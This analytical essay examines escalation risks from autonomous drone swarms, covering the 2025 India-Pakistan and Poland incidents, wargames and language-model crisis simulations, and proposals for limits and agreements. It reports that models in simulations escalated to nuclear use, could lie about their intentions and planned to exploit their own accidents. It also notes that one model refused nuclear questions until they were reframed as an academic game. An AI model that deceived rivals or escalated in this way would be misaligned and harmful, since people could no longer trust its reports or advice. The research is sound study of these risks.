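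Several things held the two countries back. McClafferty found that both saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first and believed they could control the fighting. India did not mass ground forces for an invasion. Its defences stopped most of the drones, so its leaders had few drone deaths to avenge. Most casualties in the crisis may have come from shelling and gunfire in Kashmir. The United States pressed both governments to stop, and on 10 May their senior operations officers agreed a ceasefire by telephone.

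Time also helped, because India replied to the first drone attack the next morning rather than within seconds, so people could choose the targets and the size of the reply. Even so, Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* is very sceptical of both sides' later claims of careful control and considers much of the fighting improvised. On 10 May the Pakistani officer first tried to call his Indian counterpart at 9.15 a.m. Indian time, but the Indian officer was reportedly in a meeting, and they did not speak until four hours later.

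No good public evidence shows that the drones on either side coordinated with one another. McClafferty refers to "swarm tactics", and Sohail and Aatif call India's operation a swarm attack even though they define a swarm by its coordination. The Stimson Center cites Indian press reports that Pakistan sent mostly basic drones, perhaps to clutter radars and reveal the positions of air defences. These were massed drone attacks, so the crisis shows how governments interpret large numbers of drones but not how they would interpret a swarm that rearranged itself in flight.

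Both countries responded to the crisis by arming. According to Arab News' *India and Pakistan's drone battles mark new arms race in Asia* (2025), India planned to spend as much as $470 million on drones over one to two years, and Pakistan was likely to expand production with Turkish and Chinese help. One of McClafferty's interviewees expected that the next confrontation "will not start from zero". If so, both governments will begin it thinking an attack more likely, so the same alarm will frighten them more.

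### Russian drones over Poland, September 2025

India and Pakistan disputed who had attacked first, but when drones entered Poland, the argument was about whether Russia had sent them on purpose. Nobody seriously doubted that they were Russian. On the night of 9 September 2025, during a large Russian raid on Ukraine, Poland counted 19 violations of its airspace. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down three or four drones, the first time NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones over the alliance's territory during the war.

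Russia's defence ministry said that it had not planned to strike any targets in Poland and offered to discuss the matter. Belarus said that jamming had sent the drones off course. It also said that it had warned Poland about them, and Poland's most senior general confirmed the warning. Donald Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake, but Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, insisted that it was not.

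Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, argued that one or two drones might stray because of a fault, but not 19. This argument would be strong if the drones had strayed independently, but it is weaker if they shared a cause, such as jamming. The drones' programmed routes would be much better evidence than their number, since jamming could not explain a route into Poland that someone had entered before launch.

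The damage was easy to misread too. Officials at first blamed a drone for wrecking the roof of a house in the village of Wyryki. A Polish minister later said a missile from one of Poland's own aircraft had probably hit the house. If the missile had killed the people inside, Poland might have had to decide how to respond to Russia before it knew whose weapon had killed them.

Tusk said Poland was closer to open conflict than at any time since the Second World War, but not on the brink of war. Poland asked its allies for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which applies when a member feels threatened, instead of invoking Article 5, the collective defence clause. NATO then sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern flank.

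Poland could show this restraint because the drones killed nobody and many of those it recovered were unarmed Gerberas. It also had allies to consult and no reason to fear losing its forces within minutes. As far as the public evidence shows, the drones did not coordinate with one another. If they had been armed and had turned together towards an airbase, Poland would have had far less reason to believe the incursion was an accident and far less time to ask whether it was.

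### Questions from the other side of the strait

To judge how B will react, A's assessor has to set aside what A intends and work from what B can observe. The following questions are a start:

- If A were only defending itself, what would B's radar show that it would not show at the start of an attack? If A's own officers cannot name a difference, B's officers will not find one.
- What is the largest force B could reasonably think it faces? B may count decoys as armed drones and assume that the 100 drones on the ground are about to take off.
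- What lies near the drones' route? A patrol that passes close to B's radars, leaders or nuclear forces will look like preparation to destroy them.
- Could B mistake who sent the drones, or refuse to believe that one had malfunctioned? A's past denials matter here, especially any that turned out to be false.
- Which of A's recent precautions has B seen, and does B know that its own moves prompted them?
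- What have B's leaders told their public? If they have denied an attack, their public will see A's reply as the first blow.
- How long can B wait before it has to act, and whom can it call in that time?
- What could A do that a state about to attack would not? Keeping its drones an hour's flight from B's coast would be more convincing than a promise, because A would give up the chance of surprise.

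A should put these questions to officers who don't know its plans, and give them only the radar tracks, public statements and news reports that B would have. If half the officers conclude that A is about to attack, A should change what its drones are doing before B reaches the same conclusion.

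## Using wargames and simulations to test for escalation

A wargame is an exercise in which people make the decisions of leaders or commanders in an invented conflict. Asking officers to judge A's intentions from radar tracks is already a small wargame. A full one also has players on the other side who react, so it can follow a crisis beyond the first decision. No two rival swarms are known to have met in a crisis, so games and simulations are the only way to watch such a crisis develop. They can reveal dangers nobody had thought of, but they are much worse at showing how likely those dangers are.

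### RAND's game about autonomous forces

The game closest to the strait case appears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND. In a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong described a scenario in which China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four countries had AI and autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions at that speed.

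The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, has published a summary of the moves. China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system, but this had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. The United States and Japan then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, with their warships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

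Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The move bewildered the Americans, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, using AI and ship-based drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine.

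These were the first deaths in the game. Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring, but after the submarine sank, Wong said, "It was a different game". China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which withdrew after suffering damage and casualties. China then declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

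RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The sequence of moves gives clearer evidence of two other causes, both of which the Sasakawa Peace Foundation identifies. The Americans could not understand what China's AI was trying to achieve with one destroyer, and China readily attacked uncrewed ships and aircraft. China's readiness to attack them fits Lin-Greenberg's experiments with drones, but the allies responded with less restraint than those experiments suggest.

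RAND also found that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. Both could be true if allies feel just as well protected by drones while enemies are less afraid to attack them.

Players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. But RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. A government that switches its swarm to autonomous operation to look determined may therefore make it harder for its rival to back down.

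According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's summary, RAND considered escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, as on the American and Japanese side. It considered escalation most likely when machines make the decisions and crews are in danger, as on the Chinese side. But the safer arrangement left the allies reacting while China chose when to escalate.

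### What a single game can establish

RAND calls its report exploratory, and the game is most useful as a source of possibilities. Wong recalls Schelling's remark that even intelligent people can't list things that haven't occurred to them. An AI ordering a seemingly pointless blockade is a good example of such a thing, and A's planners can now ask whether their own software might do something B would find equally baffling.

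A single game provides almost no evidence of how often such a crisis would escalate. A game that escalates the one time it is played might escalate every time or only 3 per cent of the time. The result also depends on the participants, since a more patient American team might have ignored the lost aircraft.

RAND's game also can't establish that autonomy caused the escalation, because nobody played the same crisis with crewed forces. China might have started a war in that version as well. Neither country had deployed autonomous forces on a large scale by 2020, so the machines' behaviour in the game depended on what the designers and players imagined.

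Researchers have used other games to make comparisons of this kind. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated vehicles with fully autonomous ones. They studied how well the vehicles fought, but the same method could be used to test for escalation. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games run as a randomised trial in early 2023, in which experienced players received different information about a rival's AI.

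### Language models in place of leaders

Researchers can use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to play hundreds of games in hours. In most of these experiments, the model plays a president or an adviser and chooses among actions described in words. The software that steers a swarm instead turns sensor data into movements within seconds. The experiments may therefore show what advice A's government would get from a language model after an attack, but they can't show whether A's drones would attack by mistake.

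*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with five language models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the set-up. Eight countries, each played by a model, went through a 14-day simulation that began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. They chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. All five models escalated to some degree, often in ways that were hard to predict. Arms races developed, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons.

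*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people in a wargame. The 214 human players, all with relevant professional or academic backgrounds, formed 48 teams that advised an American president. A US carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait, and the teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice. It misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to plan what to do next.

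The researchers told teams, at random, that the weapon's accuracy was high or low and that its crew was well or poorly trained. Neither had a detectable effect on the human teams' choices, although China's posture after the misfire did. Accuracy and training could still matter, because the sample was small. If the 48 teams were divided equally, comparing 24 with 24 would reliably detect only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more.

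The researchers then had three OpenAI models simulate the teams, playing 80 games with each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as people did, but GPT-4o, the most capable of the three, matched people on only 9. All three models were more likely than people to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon handle targeting.

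The members of the simulated teams also agreed with one another unrealistically, in what the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A government could therefore learn little from such a simulation about what would happen if its defence minister were unusually hawkish.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of themselves, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Both sides chose their moves at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each turn they also announced what they intended to do, and could lie.

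At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. A model threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent of them. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. No model chose any of the eight options that were concessions, even when it was losing. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of the nuclear threats and strikes, so they seldom worked.

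GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without one, it typically went no further than nuclear posturing and lost every game against the other models. With one, it typically threatened a strategic strike or worse, and won 75 per cent of the time. Payne cautions that the deadlines were built into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference. In the strait, the drones' batteries would impose a deadline of about an hour, so a test that gives players unlimited time could make A's swarm look safer than it is.

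Payne's simulation also included accidents, occasionally replacing a model's move with a more escalatory one. Only the side that made the move knew it was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had made its chosen move more extreme. Some models planned to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent would now think them reckless. If A's government reasoned the same way after a real malfunction, it might decide not to tell B that the attack was a mistake.

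Escalation also depended on the opponent. In a scenario about defending an ally, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signals, but when GPT-5.2 faced Claude in the same scenario, the game passed the threshold for using nuclear weapons. Each result comes from a single game, but they support the earlier warning that a swarm tested against a copy of itself may behave very differently against a rival's swarm.

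### How often the models choose nuclear weapons

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models separate questions instead of having them play whole games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country had to decide and how threatening the situation sounded. They asked each model every question five times and collected about 380,000 responses.

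In the escalation scenarios, the share of responses in which a model threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these responses were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to use nuclear weapons most often, but only 1.9 per cent of the time, and it was also the model most likely to choose no escalation at all.

Much of the gap between these figures and Payne's 95 per cent, but probably not all of it, arises because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single decisions. An average game in Payne's study had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 45 per cent of games would include at least one.

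The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, changing only the order of the answer options, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. Anyone who asks a model only once what A should do about B's drones may get advice that the model would not give if asked again.

### Why the results may mislead

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI models controlled two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected the models to escalate. The models carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The models avoided war again when the analysts gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told Red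 to settle the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation in such games may come from the goals the designers set rather than from the models themselves. Others blame the models' training text, which contains much more about threats and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson ran each version of their games only a few times, too few to settle the question. Their games also let players write their own moves, while Payne's had players choose from a list, and either difference could explain the contrasting results.

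In a test based on the strait, the organizers should therefore not tell the players to win. Neither government wants a war, so a game that rewards the side with the most territory or the most surviving drones would test a different crisis.

Wargames can lead human players towards conflict too. League and Dawson observe that wargames give players a strong bias towards action. Players expect something to happen in a game, and this affects how they interpret a warning. With the warning system described earlier, an alarm meant a 9 per cent chance of attack when attacks were rare. Players who expect an attack in half of all games will put the chance at 99 per cent after the same alarm. They may be right to fire in the game, but their decision is weak evidence of what officers would do on an ordinary night.

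Wording can also change the result. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models faced the same decision in a game over an invented resource called "oranium", with only the language changed. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about launching nuclear weapons but took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

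Even an instruction to avoid escalation can make a model more aggressive. When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 recommended firing on the Chinese vessels more often, although one of them was to avoid escalating the crisis. The first priority was to protect American lives, and the model may have given this too much weight.

Nothing real is at stake for the players, whether they are humans or models. Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and that models may lack anything comparable. Human players don't risk being killed, though professional officers may imagine having to answer for their decisions. The lack of stakes makes the absolute rates of escalation especially doubtful. Comparisons between two versions of a game are more trustworthy, as long as the lack of stakes affects both about equally.

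Repeating a game many times reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove a bias that every run shares. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier, apparently repeating history instead of responding to the situation. A game about a strait divided between two hostile states closely resembles a war over Taiwan, so a model could likewise repeat what people have written about such a war.

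Some scholars reject language models as substitutes for human players. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even a model that mirrored human decisions would not capture how weird people are. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, would let wargames that use language models inform policy only with an auditable safety case, a documented argument that relying on them is safe. For now, Matlin would use these games to look for failures in the models. Matlin also warns that models acting as umpires can escalate a crisis the players are trying to calm, because they decide what happens after a move.

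League and Dawson reply that real leaders may soon make decisions with advice from AI, so a realistic game should include it. If A's government uses a language model to interpret B's movements, its wargames should include that model as an adviser. Otherwise, a model's decisions are a poor substitute for those of A's officers.

### A test for the strait

A useful test would show which features of A's swarm make a false alarm more likely to end in deaths. Two teams of officers and officials play the governments of A and B in separate rooms, while a computer program moves the drones according to fixed rules. During the game, sun glint makes five of A's drones turn towards B's swarm, as in the response-ratio model. A's team can find out that this was a mistake, but B's team sees only the drones.

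The teams then play five versions of the crisis, with different players in each:

| Version | Who decides to attack | Time before each reply | Recall after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast swarm | Software | 2 seconds | No |
| Slow swarm | Software | 30 seconds | No |
| Supervised swarm | An officer | 30 seconds | No |
| Recallable swarm | Software | 2 seconds | Yes |
| Crewed aircraft | Pilots and commanders | As in real operations | Yes |

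The designers include a slow swarm because human approval has two effects. An officer may recognise a false alarm, and waiting for the officer also slows the exchange. Comparing only the fast and supervised swarms would not show which effect had helped. The designers can isolate the officer's judgement by comparing the slow and supervised swarms, and the effect of delay by comparing the fast and slow ones. Recall may be useful only when there is time to order it, so a sixth version could combine recall with slow replies.

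The games with crewed aircraft show how dangerous the crisis would be without a swarm. The aircraft should patrol the same area, carry similar weapons and make the same mistaken turn. If a third of these games end in deaths, and about a third of the swarm games do too, the results give no reason to blame the drones. This comparison can't isolate a single cause, because crewed aircraft differ from drones in speed, numbers and the risk to their pilots, but it matches the choice A's government faces between crewed aircraft and a swarm.

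Players should experience the features instead of reading about them. Lamparth and colleagues varied the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training only in the briefing, which may be one reason they found no effect. In the strait scenario, a real officer should get 30 seconds in front of a real screen when the swarm is supervised.

Both teams also need ways to avoid escalating, such as doing nothing, telephoning each other, admitting a mistake, landing some drones or asking another country to mediate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* notes that leaders in a crisis often need to slow things down until tempers cool, so teams should also be able to ask for more time. Players should be free to write their own moves. Some games should contain no false alarm, so that players don't learn to expect one.

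#### Defining escalation beforehand

A Taiwan game in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) shows why game designers must decide in advance what to count. A team of people and an AI system each played the US National Security Council, and the AI was more cautious. The human team declined to use force to defend two groups of outlying islands, but it sent escorted ships through a Chinese blockade and told China that its attack on an American satellite was an act of war. China backed down in the human team's game, but it invaded Taiwan in the game the AI played.

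The human team escalated more if escalation is measured by the American side's own moves, but the AI's game was far worse if it is measured by how the crisis ended. Researchers who chose their definition after seeing the results could therefore support either conclusion. There was only one game of each kind, so the invasion may have had nothing to do with the AI's caution.

For the strait, the designers could record the highest level that each game reaches:

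1. Nobody fires.
2. The two sides destroy drones but kill nobody.
3. Somebody dies.
4. One side attacks the other's territory.
5. A government orders a general attack.

Researchers should choose one main measure before the first game, such as the share of games that reach level 3. For every step up, they should also record whether software or a person made the decision, and whether the side that took it expected the other to see the step as escalatory. These records would let them separate accidental from inadvertent and deliberate escalation.

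#### How many games to play

Suppose deaths occur in 40 per cent of games with the fast swarm and 20 per cent with the slow one. The designers would need about 80 games of each version, or 400 for all five, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. With 10 games of each, they could reliably detect only a difference as large as roughly 20 versus 80 per cent.

Few governments could assemble enough officials for 400 games. A could use people for the two or three versions it cares about most and run the drones' part of the exchange thousands of times on a computer. Language models could play the scenario beforehand to find loopholes and confusing instructions. If A also uses language models to compare versions, it should use several models, repeat every run, vary the wording of the briefing and shuffle the order of any options. Jensen and colleagues make similar recommendations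 and also suggest checking whether a list of options leaves out the answer a model would otherwise have given.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that deaths occur in 32 of 80 games with the fast swarm, 16 with the slow one, 13 with the supervised one and 14 with crewed aircraft. The delay halved the number of deadly games, but the officer's judgement made no clear difference, since the gap between 16 and 13 could easily be chance. A commander who compared only the fast and supervised swarms would see deadly games fall from 32 to 13 and might credit the officer with an improvement that came mostly from the delay.

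These results would measure only the danger after a false alarm. Under the three-warning rule with glare, A's swarm had about a 1.1 per cent chance of a false alarm each hour, or about 10 per cent over ten hours. If 40 per cent of false alarms led to deaths, the risk of deaths from a false alarm over those ten hours would be about 4 per cent. That figure depends on every earlier estimate, so it is more useful for comparing two designs than for deciding whether a crisis is safe.

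The largest remaining uncertainty is B's software, because the designers have to guess its rules. They should repeat the computer runs under three assumptions: that B responds weakly, that it responds strongly, and that it responds only above a threshold. If the slow swarm is safer under all three, A can have some confidence in the result. If it is safer only when B responds weakly, A most needs to find out how strongly B's software would respond.

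## Choosing limits on swarms and agreements between states

If A's wargames show that a slow swarm is safer than a fast one, A can slow its own drones without asking B. Other dangers, such as B mistaking a patrol for an attack, depend on what B knows, so the two states can reduce them more easily together. No measure reduces every danger. For example, spreading out the containers does not reduce false alarms, and a hotline does not protect drones that one strike could destroy on the ground. A should start with the pressure that worries it most and look for a measure that relieves it and whose drawbacks A's commanders will still accept in a crisis.

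### Limits a state can set on its own swarm

| Limit | Pressure it relieves | Military cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the drones at many separate sites | First-strike advantage and use-or-lose pressure | More guards and crews, and more time to assemble a large attack | Every site depends on one control post |
| Restrict the search area | Attacks on places nobody meant to hit | Targets escape by leaving the area | False navigation signals lead the drones outside it |
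| Let permission to attack expire | Attacks after a ceasefire | The enemy can wait for it to run out | Operators renew it out of habit |
| Let software attack only other drones | Deaths that no person decided on | Crewed ships can come closer | Software mistakes a crewed boat for an uncrewed one |
| Require human approval for the first attack | Fighting that starts with a software error | A may lose drones while an officer decides | The officer approves whatever the software proposes |
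| Require confirmation from a different kind of sensor | False alarms with a shared cause | A misses some real attacks or notices them late | Bad weather fools both sensors |
| Cap the drones that software can send in reply | Exchanges that grow | A weak first reply to a real attack | B learns the cap and sends more drones than it allows for |
| Make the drones turn back when the link fails | Attacks that nobody can recall | B can defeat an attack by jamming | False signals convince the drones that they still have a link |
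| Stay away from rival forces and nuclear sites | Split-second reactions and fear for nuclear forces | Less surveillance and longer flights | The strait is too narrow, or B hides the sites |

Under the limit on target types, people make the decisions that would kill someone. In RAND's game about autonomous forces, the conflict changed when a submarine was sunk with its crew. Under this limit, software could not have sunk it without approval. But B could exploit the limit by putting two sailors on every boat it wanted to protect. Software can also misclassify a target, as the Patriot's software did with the Tornado.

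An expiry time is a compromise between drones that turn back as soon as they are jammed and drones that nobody can recall. Suppose that permission to attack lapses after 15 minutes without contact. In the ceasefire example, A's 30 drones lost their link at minute 10 of a 40-minute flight, so their permission would run out at minute 25, 15 minutes before they reached B's ships. To turn them back, B would have to jam them for 15 minutes without a break. An expiry time doesn't help if the link fails late, because drones that lost contact at minute 30 would still have permission when they arrived.

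Distance makes most of the other limits work better. A drone 500 metres away can arrive in 18 seconds, while one 20 kilometres away takes 12 minutes, which gives an officer time to examine the evidence and telephone the other side. However, A sees less of B's coast from farther away, and its drones spend more of their short flying time on the journey.

If B has nuclear weapons, A can forbid its drones to approach B's fixed warning radars and submarine ports. A can't do the same for mobile missile launchers, because B hides them and is unlikely to reveal their locations, even to keep A's drones away.

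A also has to decide which limits to announce. A secret cap on replies makes an accident less dangerous but doesn't reassure B, while B can work out from a published cap how many drones it needs to overwhelm A's first reply. Dispersed storage avoids this problem because B can observe the separate sites for itself, and they make a first strike less attractive even if B doesn't believe anything A says.

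### When a human veto is only nominal

A requirement for human approval can remain in force after it has stopped working as a safeguard. Suppose A's software proposes 40 attacks within 30 seconds, and an officer needs 10 seconds to examine each one, so the officer has time to examine only three. If attacks go ahead unless the officer vetoes them, the other 37 go ahead unexamined. If one of the 40 targets is a fishing boat, the chance that the officer examines it in time is 3 in 40.

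If every attack needs approval, the other 37 have to wait. That is safer for the fishing boat, but A may lose drones in the meantime, and the officer will be tempted to approve all 37 at once. Altmann and Sauer expect people to keep, at best, general oversight of fast combat, and to make individual decisions only where taking seconds to communicate and minutes to think would not mean defeat.

More time would not fully solve the problem, because people also tend to trust machines too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people did a monitoring task either with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid or without one. The group without the aid did better. The others missed events the aid didn't point out, and followed its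 wrong advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

Time pressure probably makes this worse, since people in a hurry rely more on quick intuition than on deliberate reasoning. Horowitz recommends training, because people who know a little about AI tend to be overconfident in it. He also suggests that it could be useful for operators who watch for missile attacks to distrust AI slightly too much.

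Software can give officers more time to think, or less. If better sensors let A detect a launch 20 seconds sooner and A doesn't change its firing rules, the officer gains 20 seconds. The officer loses that extra time if A uses the earlier warning to fire earlier.

Requiring approval only for the first attack suits human limits better than requiring it for all 40, because the officer has one decision to make, before any shooting has started, and can give it full attention. But the software can then attack again without approval, so A also needs a cap on later attacks.

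### Three limits applied to the strait

Suppose A and B both adopt dispersed storage, and A also adopts radar confirmation and a cap on automatic replies.

Spreading each side's 300 drones across 30 containers instead of 10 cuts the average loss to a first strike from 177 drones to 76. It also weakens the reason to launch early, because putting 200 drones in the air then saves an average of only 51, down from 118. Both sides should make this change in peacetime, because in a crisis a rival could mistake it for preparation to attack.

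Requiring radar confirmation lowers the false-alarm rate. Under the three-warning rule, with sun glare, A had a false alarm in about 1.1 per cent of hours, or about 10 per cent of ten-hour crises. Suppose A also requires a report from a radar that gives a false report in 1 per cent of hours. If the two kinds of error are independent, A would have a false alarm in about 0.011 per cent of hours, or 0.1 per cent of ten-hour crises.

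The drones' and the radar's errors may not be independent. If the radar also errs in one glare hour out of ten, perhaps because of the same weather, the ten-hour figure rises to about 1 per cent. That is a tenfold improvement rather than the hundredfold one A might have expected. Requiring radar confirmation also means that A misses more real attacks. If three of the five drones in view recognise an attack 68 per cent of the time, and the radar detects nine attacks in ten, A confirms only 61 per cent of attacks.

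The cap limits how far an exchange can grow. Suppose A's software may commit no more than 30 drones without an officer's approval, and both sides have a response ratio of 1.2. A's first mistaken move involves 5 drones, and its next two bring its total to about 23. Its fourth move would need 15 drones, but only 7 remain under the cap, so it sends those. B replies 14 seconds after the exchange began, bringing its own total to 36 drones, and A's software then stops.

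| Limit | What it changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 containers instead of 10 | Average loss to a first strike | 177 drones | 76 drones |
| 30 containers instead of 10 | Drones saved by launching 200 early | 118 | 51 |
| Radar confirmation | Chance of a false alarm in ten hours | 10% | 0.1% to 1% |
| Cap of 30 on automatic replies | Drones that both sides commit | Nearly 400 | 66 |

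The cap works without B's cooperation, but only if B's software reacts in proportion. If B's software sends 100 drones against any move by 10 or more, A's cap will not prevent that reply. The cap also weakens A's defence if B really is attacking at close range, because an officer who needs 20 seconds to lift it will be too late to help against drones that started 500 metres away.

### Notice of exercises and hotlines

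Even with these limits in place, B would not know what A's 200 airborne drones are for. Confidence-building measures address this kind of uncertainty. Horowitz cites four common kinds described by Marie-France Desjardins: sharing information, admitting inspectors and observers, agreeing "rules of the road" for military operations, and limiting how ready forces are to fight. These measures are usually less formal than arms control, and they rely on even rivals having a shared interest in avoiding a war neither chose.

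Giving notice of exercises makes innocent activity less alarming. If A tells B a week ahead that 50 drones will fly in a named area on Tuesday morning, B has little reason to be alarmed when they take off. B can also compare the notice with its radar picture, so 150 drones on Tuesday morning would be a much stronger warning than they would have been without the notice. To give notice, A has to reveal some of its plans and give up the freedom to exercise at short notice. The measure can fail if a state uses an announced exercise to hide preparations for an attack, and after one such deception other states would have little reason to trust its notices.

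A hotline lets governments ask what is happening before they respond. Washington and Moscow set one up after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and it costs almost nothing. It can't help during an exchange that grows past 200 drones in 42 seconds, but it can help in the minutes between an automatic order to attack and the first impact, if the swarms are far enough apart and both sides can still recall their drones. Somebody also has to answer promptly. On the last day of the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, officers from the two sides took four hours to connect.

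A and B could keep the line staffed throughout any crisis and give the officers on each end authority to order a halt. Without that authority, the officers could only pass messages to people who might be asleep or in a meeting.

### An Autonomous Incidents Agreement

Horowitz proposes a more specific arrangement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two navies often met in contested waters, and either could misunderstand what the other's ships were doing. The agreement set up procedures for giving notice and sharing information. Horowitz himself judges that it reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly.

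An Autonomous Incidents Agreement would create a similar forum for military systems that use machine learning. States would share information about the systems they deploy and notify one another when something went wrong. The United States and China could build such an agreement on their existing dialogue about incidents at sea.

In the strait, the agreement might require A to tell B how many drones are on patrol, what area they must stay in, and whether they can attack without approval. If sun glint made five of them turn towards B's swarm, A would report the mistake at once and say what it was doing about it.

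B would have to decide whether to believe the report, since an attacking state might send the same message to gain time. Suppose B puts the chance of an attack at 60 per cent. It thinks A would send the message in 95 per cent of malfunctions and in half of real attacks. The message then lowers B's estimate only to 44 per cent. If B thinks the drones would turn back within a minute in 90 per cent of malfunctions but only 2 per cent of attacks, seeing them turn back lowers its estimate from 60 per cent to 3 per cent. The agreement would therefore be most useful if it committed each side to an action the other could see, such as flying away from the other's forces after any unexplained manoeuvre.

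Horowitz acknowledges that outsiders can't directly observe how autonomous a system is, so some doubt will always remain, and he expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. He also acknowledges that governments may refuse to share information that reveals what their systems can do or helps a rival make its own more reliable. He suggests starting with safety methods that don't improve a weapon's performance, but admits that nobody yet knows how that would work technically.

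Some shared norms already exist. By Horowitz's count, sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It sets general standards of behaviour but doesn't provide a hotline for A to use if five drones turn the wrong way.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments. Horowitz sees such pledges as promising because the United States usually opposes limits on its military capabilities but accepted this one.

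The pledge addresses a danger that dates back to the Cold War, when the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and received no answer from the General Staff, it would pass authority to launch to local commanders. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. A firm rule about human control would prohibit a system that went further and launched by itself.

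For drone swarms, the statement covers only the last step of escalation. It should prevent a false alarm in a conventional swarm from automatically setting off nuclear weapons, but it doesn't restrict the swarm itself. It also doesn't stop a government from using AI to interpret warnings and giving the result to a frightened leader, who would still make the decision, but with the same automation bias as the officer in the strait.

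Horowitz notes that the states that feel most vulnerable may be the least willing to give up the option of an automatic trigger. They would probably need more secure nuclear forces before they agreed to do so.

### The case for a ban

Altmann and Sauer favour a binding treaty that would prohibit states from deploying and using autonomous weapons. They argue on strategic grounds that armed forces competing to react faster will remove human checks one after another, and that no state can safely stop unless the others do too.

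They add that autonomous weapons will spread easily. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and a large state programme, but autonomy depends mainly on software, which people can copy or steal. A state that gains an advantage will soon face rivals with similar weapons, and all of them will be less secure.

The proposed treaty would prohibit a military practice without restricting the technology behind it. The precedent is the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which allows other uses of lasers. A similar rule could forbid weapons that select and attack targets without human control, while still permitting self-driving cars and drones that navigate by themselves.

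Altmann and Sauer considered three alternatives and rejected them:

- A moratorium would be too easy to break, because civilian industry would keep developing the technology.
- A voluntary code of conduct might improve compliance with the laws of war, but would do nothing about escalation.
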